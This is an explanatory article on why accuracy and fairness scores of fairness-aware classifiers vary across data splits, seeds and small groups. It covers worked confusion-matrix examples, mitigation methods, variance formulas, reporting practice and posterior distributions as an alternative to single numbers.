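# Accuracy and fairness scores of fairness-aware classifiers: why single numbers are unstable and what posterior distributions add

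## Group error counts, accuracy and fairness scores

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes, such as loan applicants into good and bad risks. A fairness-aware classifier is trained or adjusted to reduce differences in how it treats groups, such as younger and older applicants. Researchers mostly compare these classifiers by accuracy, which is the share of all cases the classifier gets right, and by fairness scores, which measure how far its results differ between groups. Both are calculated from a limited set of test cases, and both can change when someone splits the data again or retrains the classifier. In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) propose replacing each single score with a probability distribution over the values it might take.

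### The counts behind the scores

Suppose a bank tests a classifier on people whose repayment record it already knows, treating good risks as positives and bad risks as negatives. True positives (TP) are good risks the classifier labels good, and false negatives (FN) are good risks it labels bad. False positives (FP) are bad risks it labels good, and true negatives (TN) are bad risks it labels bad. The counts of these four outcomes make up the confusion matrix.

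To study fairness, a researcher fills in one such matrix for each sensitive group, the people who share a value of a protected attribute such as age band or sex. The example below shows the results of two classifiers, A and B, on an invented test set of 300 applicants, of whom 240 are over 25 and 60 are 25 or under.

| Classifier and group | TP | FN | FP | TN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, older | 150 | 18 | 42 | 30 | 240 |
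| A, younger | 27 | 8 | 14 | 11 | 60 |
| B, older | 144 | 24 | 38 | 34 | 240 |
| B, younger | 29 | 6 | 13 | 12 | 60 |

Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of people, with the counts summed over both groups. Classifier A labels 218 of the 300 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.727, and B labels 219 correctly, an accuracy of 0.730. Older applicants make up four fifths of the test set, so overall accuracy mostly reflects their results. It doesn't show that A labels 75.0% of the older group correctly but only 63.3% of the younger group.

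Fairness scores use the same counts but keep the groups apart. The true positive rate (TPR) is TP/(TP + FN), the share of actual positives that the classifier labels positive. The equal-opportunity gap is the difference in TPR between two groups, and zero is ideal. The criterion comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who had cases like lending in mind: people who would pay a loan back should have the same chance of getting it, whichever group they belong to. For A the rates are 150/168 = 0.893 among older applicants and 27/35 = 0.771 among younger ones, a gap of 0.121. For B they are 144/168 = 0.857 and 29/35 = 0.829, a gap of 0.029. (The gaps come from the unrounded rates.)

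The demographic-parity gap is the difference between two groups in the share of people labelled positive, whether or not they turn out to be good risks. A labels 80.0% of older and 68.3% of younger applicants positive, a gap of 0.117. B's gap is 0.058. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups differ in their outcomes. In the invented data, good risks make up 70.0% of the older group and 58.3% of the younger, so a perfect classifier would have a demographic-parity gap of 0.117, the same as A's, and an equal-opportunity gap of zero.

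Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is FP/(FP + TN), the share of actual negatives labelled positive. The equalized-odds gap is therefore a pair of differences. For A, they are 0.121 in TPR and 0.023 in FPR, and for B, they are 0.029 and 0.008.

Papers combine this pair into one number in different ways. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the two absolute differences, which gives 0.145 for A and 0.036 for B on a scale from 0 to 2. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) prints a formula that adds the signed differences, so a gap in favour of one group can cancel a gap in favour of the other. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine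 learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) rescales its fairness measures so that 1 rather than 0 means perfect fairness. Anyone who compares scores across papers therefore has to check the formula first. The choice of metric also varies. Hort and colleagues counted 109 fairness metrics in the 324 publications with experiments that they surveyed. Demographic parity, measured as a difference, was the most common with 136 uses, followed by equal opportunity with 91. Nearly half of the publications used only one fairness metric.

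B has higher accuracy than A and smaller gaps on all three fairness criteria, but its lead in accuracy is one more correct decision among 300 people. Its smaller equal-opportunity gap comes from approving two more of the 35 younger good risks and six fewer of the 168 older ones. Approving one more or one fewer younger good risk changes accuracy by 0.003 and the equal-opportunity gap by 0.029, which is as large as B's entire gap.

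Hardt and colleagues explicitly set this kind of problem aside. They noted that with two groups, two outcomes and two possible labels, their criteria depend on only eight parameters, which can be estimated very accurately from samples as long as groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. That simplification was sensible for a paper about definitions, but it does not hold for a test set with 60 people in the smaller group, where one of A's eight counts is only 8.

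### Three places to intervene

Methods for making a classifier fairer change the training data (pre-processing), the training itself (in-processing) or the finished predictions (post-processing). Of the 341 publications that Hort and colleagues collected up to 2022, 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, and some used more than one.

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, changes the training data by giving each case a weight, so that group and outcome are statistically independent in the weighted data. Suppose the 300 applicants above were training cases. Good risks make up 203 of them, or 67.7%. If age and outcome were independent, the younger group of 60 would contain 40.6 good risks and 19.4 bad risks, but it has 35 and 25. Each younger good risk therefore gets a weight of 40.6/35 = 1.16, and each younger bad risk gets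 a weight of 19.4/25 = 0.78. Any learning algorithm that accepts weights can then train on the weighted data.

Fair empirical risk minimisation, a method by Michele Donini and colleagues (2018), changes how a classifier is trained. A learning algorithm normally selects the classifier with the smallest average error on the training data. This method also requires the error among people with the same actual outcome to be roughly equal across groups. Barrainkua and colleagues use it in their experiments with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard algorithm that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin.

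The method of Hardt and colleagues changes a trained classifier's output without changing the classifier. If the classifier produces a score, the method sets a separate cut-off for each group. If it produces only yes or no, the method flips some answers at random, with probabilities that depend on the group. For classifier A, approving each rejected younger applicant with a probability of 0.53 would raise the younger group's expected TPR from 0.771 to 0.893 and close the equal-opportunity gap. It would also lower the expected accuracy from 0.727 to 0.721, since some of the newly approved applicants are bad risks. The method finds the probabilities that satisfy the fairness criterion with the fewest expected errors, but it calculates them from group rates that are also estimated from a finite sample.

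### How researchers produce the scores

In hold-out evaluation, a researcher trains the classifier on one part of the data and tests it once on the rest. Because the test cases are not used in training, the results give a realistic estimate of performance on new people. However, holding out test cases leaves fewer for training, and a different random split would have put different people in the test set.

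K-fold cross-validation makes fuller use of scarce data. The researcher divides the data into K folds of about equal size, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has served as the test set. The researcher then averages the K results into one score. With K = 10, each person appears in a test set once, and each training run uses nine tenths of the data. This produces ten classifiers, any two of which share eight of their nine training folds.

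Hort and colleagues found that 47 publications used cross-validation, nearly always with ten or five folds. A single split was more common, most often with 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, or 70% and 30%. Of the 324 publications with experiments, only 143 reported the number of runs with different splits, most often ten, followed by five.

Papers then usually report each metric's mean and standard deviation, which measures how widely the single runs scatter around the mean. Friedler and colleagues did this in 2018 with ten random splits per method, and the practice has changed little since. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) averages accuracy and fairness over 20 random 70/30 splits. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a typical entry for a face-image classifier gives 86.57 ± 0.18 for accuracy and 6.76 ± 0.34 for the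 gap between groups, both in percent. *FairSplit* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over five random seeds, the starting values for a program's random choices, but includes no significance tests. Each seed changes the data split, the model's initial state and the order of the training examples.

Such a table reports each metric separately, so readers cannot tell whether the runs with high accuracy were also the fair ones.

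### German Credit and Adult Income

German Credit, one of two datasets that recur throughout this literature, describes 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975. Each person has 20 attributes and a label of good or bad risk. When age is the sensitive attribute, researchers usually split the data at age 25. Friedler and colleagues trace this choice to a 2009 analysis by Kamiran and Calders, who found that it produced the largest disparity. Le Quy and colleagues count 190 people (19%) aged 25 or under, of whom 42.1% are labelled "bad", against 27.2% of the older group. That leaves about 110 younger people labelled good risks. In ten-fold cross-validation, each test fold contains about eleven of them, and the fold's TPR for the younger group depends on those eleven.

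*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) points out other weaknesses in German Credit. The dataset covers only applicants whom the bank had approved, deliberately over-represents bad risks, and has serious coding errors in its original documentation. One code covers both single men and women who are divorced, separated or married, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex from the data, although many fairness papers have used sex as the sensitive attribute. Barrainkua and colleagues use age, which does not have this defect. They chose German Credit partly because it is small enough to make the scores uncertain and to let them repeat cross-validation thousands of times.

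Adult Income is much larger, with 48,842 records from the 1994 US census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, often with sex as the sensitive attribute. German Credit has no ready-made split, so authors make their own, but Adult comes with one, which *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) gives as 32,561 training and 16,281 test cases. Friedler and colleagues instead discarded the test part and divided the training part again. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers reused their code in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020) and ended up with 10,054 test cases. Fabris and colleagues call the prediction task contrived and the $50,000 threshold arbitrary, and warn that both accuracy and fairness depend heavily on the threshold.

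In the 2022 survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% of the publications with experiments used the Adult dataset and 30% used German Credit. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) still uses Adult, reporting means and variances over ten seeds.

### Prior and posterior

In Bayesian statistics, a researcher describes an unknown quantity, such as a classifier's true positive rate among all younger applicants, by assigning probabilities to its possible values. The prior distribution gives these probabilities before the researcher sees the data, and the posterior distribution gives them afterwards. Ji and colleagues start from a flat prior, which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally probable. Each good risk that the classifier labels correctly shifts probability towards higher rates, and each one it labels incorrectly shifts it towards lower rates. The posterior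 is wide after a handful of cases and narrows as more are added.

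## How far the scores move when only the data sample changes

Researchers usually have only one dataset, so they study the effect of the sample by splitting it in different ways or drawing smaller samples from it. Friedler and colleagues reported in 2018 that fairness scores often change noticeably when this is done, and they knew of no earlier paper that had mentioned it. Such changes mean that a score does not depend mainly on the method that produced the classifier.

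### Random splits and subsamples

Friedler and colleagues compared four ordinary classifiers (an SVM, a decision tree, naive Bayes and logistic regression) with four fairness-aware methods. Calders and Verwer's method trains a separate model for each group, and Feldman and colleagues' method alters people's attributes so that their distributions match across groups. Kamishima and colleagues' method adds a fairness penalty to logistic regression, and Zafar and colleagues' method limits the statistical association between group and decision. Friedler and colleagues ran every method on the same five datasets, using ten random splits into two thirds for training and one third for testing.

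| Dataset | Outcome to predict | People | People in a test third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ricci | Promotion of firefighters after an exam | 118 | 40 |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | 334 |
| COMPAS, violent crime | Rearrest for a violent crime | 4,010 | 1,337 |
| COMPAS, any crime | Rearrest within two years | 6,167 | 2,056 |
| Adult Income | Income above $50,000 | 30,162 | 10,054 |

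The COMPAS data are records that the news organisation ProPublica collected on people in a Florida county. The authorities had scored these people with COMPAS, a tool for assessing the risk of reoffending.

Friedler and colleagues found that no method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset, and they saw "tremendous variation" in a single method's results between the ten splits. For the Adult dataset, they drew each method's standard deviation over the ten splits as a rectangle around its mean. They measured fairness here by disparate impact, the share of the disadvantaged group labelled positive divided by the same share in the advantaged group. With sex as the sensitive attribute, the method of Zafar and colleagues offered perhaps the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but its disparate impact varied so much between splits that Friedler and colleagues thought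 it might be a less desirable choice. The same method varied much more when it had to handle race and sex together, which divides the same people into smaller groups, than when it handled either alone.

A new random split changes both the people a classifier is trained on and the people it is tested on. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, separated the two effects. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people from each of eight datasets. In one version, they trained a new classifier on every sample and measured its fairness, and in the other, they trained a single classifier and measured its fairness on every sample. The fairness scores varied in both versions, with large variation on datasets such as HELOC, which covers applications for home-equity credit. Even a fixed classifier can therefore get different fairness scores from different samples of 1,000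 people.

Such movement can change the result of an audit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) used 20 random splits of COMPAS and Adult, with two thirds of the data for training. For one small group, the demographic-parity gap would have exceeded a fixed limit in roughly half of the splits.

### Repeated cross-validation of German Credit

Cross-validation tests every person once, so its scores should depend less on who lands in the test set than scores from a single split do. Barrainkua and colleagues checked how stable it is by running ten-fold cross-validation on German Credit 100 times, dividing the 1,000 people into folds differently each time. They plotted each run's average accuracy against its average equal-opportunity gap. Each method's 100 points were spread out, whereas perfectly stable scores would have put them all in the same place. The fairness scores varied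 more than accuracy did. They also found that the demographic-parity gap was unstable, as was predictive parity, which compares how often a positive prediction is correct in each group.

Recent results for image classifiers look similar. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, the standard deviations for 14 training methods on a dataset of celebrity faces range from 0.14 to 0.75 percentage points for accuracy and from 0.58 to 5.76 for equalized odds.

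Some methods were much less stable than others on German Credit, notably the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues. Barrainkua and colleagues measured this by running 10,000 cross-validations. Around each result, they calculated a region of accuracy and fairness values that should hold 95% of the probability, under a standard assumption about the correlation between folds. For an SVM alone, this region had an area of 0.0201 and on average held nearly all of the 10,000 results. For an SVM followed by post-processing, a region of almost the same size held 94.1% of them, and for logistic regression followed by post-processing, 90.3%. One likely reason is that post-processing relies on rates estimated from the small group and on randomly flipping some predictions.

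This instability also affects published comparisons. Barrainkua and colleagues looked at the partition of German Credit that Donini and colleagues had used in 2018. On that partition, post-processing combined with a non-linear SVM gave an accuracy of 0.71 and an equal-opportunity gap of 0.11, compared with 0.61 and 0.15 for a linear SVM. The non-linear version therefore looked clearly better on both measures, but this result lay in the tail of the 10,000 cross-validations. If differences of up to 0.01 count as ties, the non-linear version was better on at least one measure and worse on neither in only 46% of them. In another 32%, it was more accurate but less fair.

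The same partition also gave an unusual result for a second comparison, in which the linear version of Donini and colleagues' method beat the linear SVM with post-processing. In this comparison, though, the winner also came out ahead in 83% of the cross-validations.

All of these cross-validations test the same 1,000 people. The scores scatter because each new partition changes which of these people the classifier learns from before it classifies a given person. The clouds therefore leave out the uncertainty about how the method would perform on 1,000 other people.

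### Why fairness scores move more than accuracy

Barrainkua and colleagues attribute the extra variability of fairness scores to minority groups, which are often hard for classifiers to learn. Fairness scores also vary more because they divide by far fewer people than accuracy does.

A test fold of German Credit contains 100 people, but the younger group's TPR depends only on the younger good risks, who number about eleven. If the classifier changes its prediction for one of them, the fold's accuracy moves by 1 percentage point and the younger group's TPR by about 9. Averaging over ten folds divides both changes by ten, so the TPR is still about nine times as sensitive. If a new partition leads the classifiers to reject five more of the 110 younger good risks in the full dataset, that alone changes the equal-opportunity gap by 4.5 points and accuracy by half a point.

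New people add variation of their own. Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of p in some group, and the test set contains n actual positives from that group. If each of them is an independent draw, the measured rate has a variance (its average squared distance from p) of p(1 − p)/n. The two groups consist of different people, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances:

Variance of the TPR gap = p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀

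Here n₁ and n₀ count only the actual positives in each group. The square root of this variance is the standard error. In reasonably large samples, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap.

In the invented bank example, classifier A had a TPR of 0.893 among 168 older good risks and 0.771 among 35 younger ones. With these as the true rates, the formula gives a standard error of 0.075 for the gap, compared with 0.026 for A's accuracy. A's measured gap of 0.121 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The younger group accounts for 90% of the gap's variance, so testing more people helps little unless many of them are young. Doubling the number of older applicants would reduce the standard error only to 0.073, while doubling the number of younger applicants would reduce it to 0.056.

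If a classifier on German Credit had true positive rates of 90% in the older group and 80% in the younger one, the standard error of the gap would be 12.7 points in a single fold and 4.0 points over the whole dataset. The second figure is approximate because the formula assumes one fixed classifier, while cross-validation trains ten. Reshuffling the folds cannot remove this 4.0-point error because it adds no new people.

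Ignoring the sign of the gap can also inflate the average. If a classifier had a TPR of 80% in both groups, chance alone would still produce an average absolute gap of about 10 points per fold. A researcher who averaged the absolute gaps over ten folds would still report a gap of about that size, because positive and negative gaps would no longer cancel out.

### How many labelled cases a gap needs

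In 2020, Ji and colleagues used a simulation to show how much data it takes to estimate the gap between two groups' true positive rates precisely. In their simulated population, the minority makes up 20% of people, and 20% of each group are actual positives. The true positive rate is 95% in one group and 90% in the other, a gap of 5 points. Over 10,000 simulated runs for each sample size, they found that it takes at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance that the estimated gap lies between 4 and 6 points.

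The variance formula gives nearly the same answer. Among N people, 0.04N are positives from the minority and 0.16N are positives from the majority. If the minority has the lower rate, the variance is:

(0.90 × 0.10)/(0.04N) + (0.95 × 0.05)/(0.16N) = 2.55/N

For 95% of estimates to fall within 1 percentage point of the true gap, 1.96 standard errors must equal 0.01. This requires about 98,000 people, of whom only about 3,900 are minority positives. If the minority had the higher rate instead, about 67,000 people would be enough, so the simulation's result fits the case where the minority has the lower rate.

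Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of N, a margin of 2 points needs a quarter as many people as a margin of 1 point, or about 24,500. A margin of 5 points, roughly what is needed to get the sign of this gap right reliably, still takes about 3,900 people, nearly four times the size of the German Credit dataset. With the 10,054 test cases that Ji and colleagues had for Adult, the margin would be about 3 points.

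Ji and colleagues also drew small labelled samples from real test sets. For each of four datasets, they took 1,000 random samples of 50, 100 and 200 cases and compared the TPR gap in each sample with the gap in the full test set. Many estimates were at least two or three times too large, and a relatively large percentage had the wrong sign, which made the wrong group look disadvantaged. A sample of 200 people from the simulated population would contain about eight positives from the minority and 32 from the majority, and the estimated gap would have the wrong sign about 35% of the time.

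This can also happen when the groups are similar in size. One dataset divides customers of a Portuguese bank into two such groups by age, and the task is to predict who takes out a term deposit. Only 11% of customers do. With 100 labelled cases and a small neural network as the classifier, the estimated accuracy gap was off by 4.4 points on average, but the estimated TPR gap was off by 25.9 points, because a sample of 100 customers contains only about eleven positives across both groups.

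For German Credit, with age as the sensitive attribute and the same kind of classifier, the average error in the TPR gap was 8.9 points with 100 labelled cases and 4.7 points with 200. These figures understate the error because Ji and colleagues treated the gap in the full test set as the true one. That set has only 334 people, so a sample of 200 contains 60% of them. Ji and colleagues propose using unlabelled cases as well to reduce such errors.

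### Groups of a few people

When a group has very few positives, its TPR can move only in large steps, and sometimes it cannot be calculated. In *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) counted 56 possible confusion matrices for five people and 176,851 for 100 people. In a small group, each possible matrix carries more weight, including those with extreme scores, and adding one person can noticeably change how likely each score is. Six of the 56 matrices for five people contain no actual positives, which leaves the TPR undefined, whereas accuracy always has a value. When Ji and colleagues divided the people in Adult by race, they could not calculate the average error of the plain TPR gap even for samples of 200, because some samples contained no positives from one group.

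Current benchmarks that compare many groups also report wide intervals. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of deepfake videos on eight groups defined by gender and race. One detector scores 41.05 for differences in false positive rates, with a 95% interval from 24.75 to 69.06. The interval comes from resampling the test videos, so it does not include variation from retraining the detector.

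Very small groups can determine whether a fairness method appears to work. When there are several groups, researchers often report the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, and a group of one or two people can easily have a rate of 0 or 1. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a COMPAS test set of 1,235 people that includes seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. One classifier had an equalized-odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people removed only those eight defendants and reduced the gap to 0.296.

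Narla then applied a post-processing method designed to reduce the demographic-parity gap. For logistic regression, the gap appeared to grow from 0.545 to 0.714 with all groups included, but it shrank from 0.385 to 0.187 without the eight defendants. For a random forest, another common classifier, the gap also grew with all groups included, from 0.568 to 0.714, and shrank without the smallest ones, from 0.202 to 0.163.

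## The case for averages over repeated runs, and its limits

If scores change from one run to the next, the obvious remedy is to average many runs. The average of n independent runs has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of a single run, so the average of 25 runs varies a fifth as much as a single run. Averaging needs no prior, and it works for any source of variation that a researcher can sample repeatedly, such as the data split or the random seed.

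Repeating runs is not enough on its own, however. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, tells authors to state the number of runs, the seeds and the tuning procedure, and to tune competing methods the same way as their own. Under the author checklist in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), authors should also name the source of variation behind their error bars and state whether a ± figure is a standard deviation or a standard error. With 25 runs, the standard deviation is five times the standard error.

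### Sixteen runs with the same seed

Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021) tested in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* whether scores change between training runs when the researcher changes nothing. They reproduced 27 techniques for training image classifiers (22 debiasing methods and five baselines without debiasing) and trained 16 models with each. For each technique, all 16 runs used the same network, training and test data, order of training examples, initial weights and seed. The models still differed because parallel processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. They scored all 432 models on seven fairness metrics.

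The largest range found for the demographic-parity gap was 12.6 percentage points, for a debiasing method for face images. Its gap was 27.3% in the fairest of 16 runs and 39.9% in the least fair. The standard deviation over those runs was 2.9 points, so most runs were much closer together than the two extremes. Some techniques hardly varied. For one object-recognition baseline, the gap moved by less than 0.1 points. In another experiment, two runs of the same method had disparate impact scores of 17.9% and 20.4%, on a version of the metric where zero is ideal. These scores fell on either side of a 20% limit that had played a part in a US legal case.

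Gradient reversal, a debiasing method, trains a network to do its task while making it hard to tell a case's group from the network's internal features. Qian and colleagues compared it with its baseline on bias amplification, which measures how far a model exaggerates the links between group and label in its training data. In one pair of runs, gradient reversal scored 6.1% and the baseline 7.8%, so the method seemed to work. Averaged over 16 runs, it scored 8.7% and the baseline 7.4%, so it had made the bias worse. A Mann-Whitney U-test, which checks whether values in one set tend to be higher than in another, gave a p-value of 0.0011. If the two techniques had the same distribution of scores, a difference at least this large would come up about once in 900 experiments.

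Qian and colleagues found that in 14 of 154 comparisons of a debiasing method with its baseline, the method was less fair on average, but at least one of its runs was fairer than at least one of the baseline's. A researcher who compared only one run of each could therefore have been misled, but the count of 14 doesn't measure how often this would happen.

Few researchers at the time would have noticed that scores vary between runs. Of the 32 papers on fairness in deep learning that Qian and colleagues found at major conferences between 2016 and 2020, only 11 (34.4%) used multiple runs. They recommend statistical tests as well as repeated runs. Their own 16 runs all used one test set, so averaging reduces the noise from training but not the noise from testing on only those images.

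### Tuning before averaging

Averages can also be steady but misleading if the researcher has set up the classifiers badly. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) argued in *FairPrep* that much of the variation Friedler and colleagues had seen between data splits came from not tuning the hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Friedler and colleagues had tuned the fairness-aware methods but left the ordinary classifiers at their default settings.

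Schelter and colleagues tested this on German Credit with logistic regression and decision trees, using sex as the sensitive attribute. They trained each classifier with default settings and with settings chosen by five-fold cross-validation on the training data, and combined it with several pre-processing and post-processing methods. They repeated this with 16 random seeds, each giving a new split into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data, for 1,344 runs in total. In many cases, the tuned classifiers were more accurate and their fairness scores varied less. This was true, for example, of disparate impact when they reweighed the training data.

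The experiment supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that the high variability is "often an artifact" of missing tuning. Schelter and colleagues show the results in scatter plots but don't measure how much of the variance tuning removes, and in their discussion they write only that the variability "might be an artifact". They also could not reproduce the original results directly, partly because the earlier code did not fix the seeds for its splits.

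Tuning also does not reduce the sampling error that comes from a small test set. A fifth of German Credit is 200 people, of whom about 62 are recorded as women, and about 40 of those women would be good risks. Even if a perfectly tuned classifier had a true positive rate (TPR) of 85% for both sexes, the variance formula for the TPR gap would give a standard error of about 6.7 points.

Schelter and colleagues give stronger evidence that a flawed protocol can make an average misleading. They found that the code of Friedler and colleagues tuned fairness-aware methods on the test set, which makes those methods look better than they would on new people. Every split repeats this error, so averaging over more splits does not remove it. They also ran an experiment on the 118 firefighters in the Ricci data, leaving the numerical attributes on their original scales. Logistic regression then often failed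 to learn anything useful and classified fewer than half of the cases correctly, while decision trees were unaffected. The mean and standard deviation of such runs mainly reflect the lack of scaling.

Later work supports the advice to tune the baselines. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, whose experiments took more than 10,000 GPU hours, found that many debiasing methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary classifier. But tuning relies on a finite sample too. The benchmark sorted each method's selected model into one of four categories, based on whether it helped or harmed each group compared with the ordinary classifier, first on the validation data used for selection and then on the test data. Only one of the 13 alternatives, a form of random data augmentation, kept its category from validation to test on all seven datasets, and two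 others kept theirs on only two datasets.

### Reporting practice in 2026

Recent papers repeat their experiments, but some do so more often than others. In *FairRF*, d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues (2026) used 20 data splits to test a method that searches for random forests with good combinations of accuracy and fairness. They ran every competing method on the same splits and compared the methods one metric at a time with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the differences between two methods on the same split. They also reported an effect size, the probability that a run of one method scores higher than a run of the other.

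In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) averaged results over three random splits. They compared traditional debiasing methods with methods that prompt a large language model, and found the traditional ones significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they applied a Mann-Whitney test to the pooled results of eight methods per side. The prompting methods contributed 24 values, from three runs each. The traditional methods contributed 96, because each was run three times with each of four base classifiers.

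*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* reports averages over five runs in its main table and puts the standard deviations in an appendix. It then ranks the methods on each dataset and uses Friedman and Nemenyi tests to check whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

These three papers do more than many others. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that researchers ordinarily report fairness metrics as single numbers, although these are noisy estimates. Ignoring the noise can lead researchers to mistake chance fluctuations in small groups for bias and to overlook small but real gaps in large ones. The same habit appears in software defect prediction, where *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that the most common choice was to run the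 validation procedure just once. Twenty-six studies did this, while six repeated the procedure 100 times.

### What a mean and standard deviation leave out

Even when a researcher has tuned everything properly, a mean and a standard deviation for each method don't give the probability that one method is better than another, which is what readers usually want to know.

Means and standard deviations over repeated runs don't show how often one method beats another on the same split. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods that build fairness into training, reports an accuracy of 75.42 ± 2.03% for an ordinary classifier on German Credit, over ten runs with new splits and seeds. Two methods with a similar spread might average 75.4% and 74.4%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. If their results are unrelated from split to split, the difference between them has a standard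 deviation of 2.8 points, and the first method is more accurate on about 64% of splits, assuming normally distributed differences. If the same splits are easy or hard for both methods, with a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.9 points, and the first method is more accurate on about 87% of splits.

Even a win rate of 87% measures only how often the first method wins on a single split of this dataset, not the probability that it is better. After enough repetitions, a researcher could know that rate almost exactly and still be unsure which method would do better on other people's data. The effect size in *FairRF* also describes single runs.

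Separate averages also don't show how accuracy and fairness vary together. Suppose a new method beats its baseline on accuracy in five of ten splits and on fairness in five of ten. If both wins occur in the same five splits, the new method is better on both measures half the time and worse on both half the time. If the fairness wins occur in the other five splits, the new method is better on one measure and worse on the other in every split. The means and standard deviations can be identical in the two cases, but a bank choosing between the methods would want to know which case applies.

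D'Alosio and colleagues partly address this by counting how often each method's solutions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other solution is at least as good on both measures and better on one. No method was a clear winner when they combined equal opportunity with measures of predictive performance. But such a count gives a narrow win, which another split might reverse, as much weight as a wide one. They also averaged the scores of all of *FairRF*'s solutions when comparing it with methods that return a single classifier, and an average of one accurate but unfair classifier and one fair but inaccurate classifier may describe neither.

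### Why absolute gaps do not average out to zero

Fairness researchers often take the absolute value of the gap before averaging, as d'Alosio and colleagues and Li and colleagues both did in 2026, following earlier studies. Errors in opposite directions then no longer cancel, which biases the average by an amount that depends on how noisy the gap is.

If the measured gap is normally distributed around a true gap of zero, with a standard deviation of σ, its average absolute value is:

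σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.80σ

With σ = 0.07, this comes to 0.056. More runs only make the wrong answer look more certain. After 100 independent runs, the average absolute gap would be about 0.056 with a standard error of 0.004, which a reader could easily mistake for firm evidence of unfairness. The table below gives the expected average absolute gap for other true gaps, with the same σ.

| True gap | Average absolute gap |
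|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 |
| 0.03 | 0.061 |
| 0.07 | 0.082 |
| 0.14 | 0.141 |

The inflation almost disappears when the true gap is twice the standard deviation, but a perfectly fair classifier and one with a true gap of 3 points are hard to tell apart. The inflation also doesn't cancel when a researcher compares two methods, because it depends on how noisy each one is. If both had a true gap of zero but one had a σ of 0.05, that one would look fairer because its measured gap would average 0.040, compared with 0.056 for the other.

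Some of the average fairness gaps that Li and colleagues report are about as small as sampling noise alone would produce. One of their datasets covers 30,000 credit card customers, about 60% of them women. The favourable outcome is not defaulting, which applies to about 78% of customers. For seven of the eight traditional debiasing methods, the average absolute equal-opportunity gap between the sexes is between 0.004 and 0.007. The published accuracy and recall imply true positive rates of about 96%, so the gap in a test set of 6,000 people has a standard error of about 0.006. Even a method with exactly equal true positive rates would therefore have an average absolute gap of about 0.005. These seven methods may all be very fair, but the differences between their scores don't justify ranking them.

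Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem extends to the summaries researchers use for many groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, which for two groups is the absolute gap. They proved the upward bias for several summaries using Jensen's inequality, which in this case means that the average of absolute values cannot be smaller than the absolute value of the average. For the others, they simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. A classifier that was equally accurate for everyone would therefore appear less fair across 40 language groups than across 15 age groups.

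For one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, Lum and colleagues could calculate the bias exactly. It equals the average sampling variance of the group rates, so a researcher can estimate that quantity and subtract it:

Corrected variance = observed variance − average of the groups' sampling variances

Suppose 100 groups of 50 people all have the same true accuracy, 80%. Each group's measured accuracy has a sampling variance of 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies would scatter with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The correction removes this scatter on average.

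An ordinary error bar does not solve the problem. Error bars are often calculated with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test set with replacement. Each resample adds its own noise to the noise already in the test set. When Lum and colleagues simulated those 100 equally accurate groups 1,000 times, the 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance of zero, even with the correction above. After they also corrected for the resampling noise, the intervals included zero in 99.7% of the simulations.

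They then applied both versions to a classifier trained on Adult. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. The doubly corrected intervals included zero in both cases, so the data could not rule out that the rates were equal.

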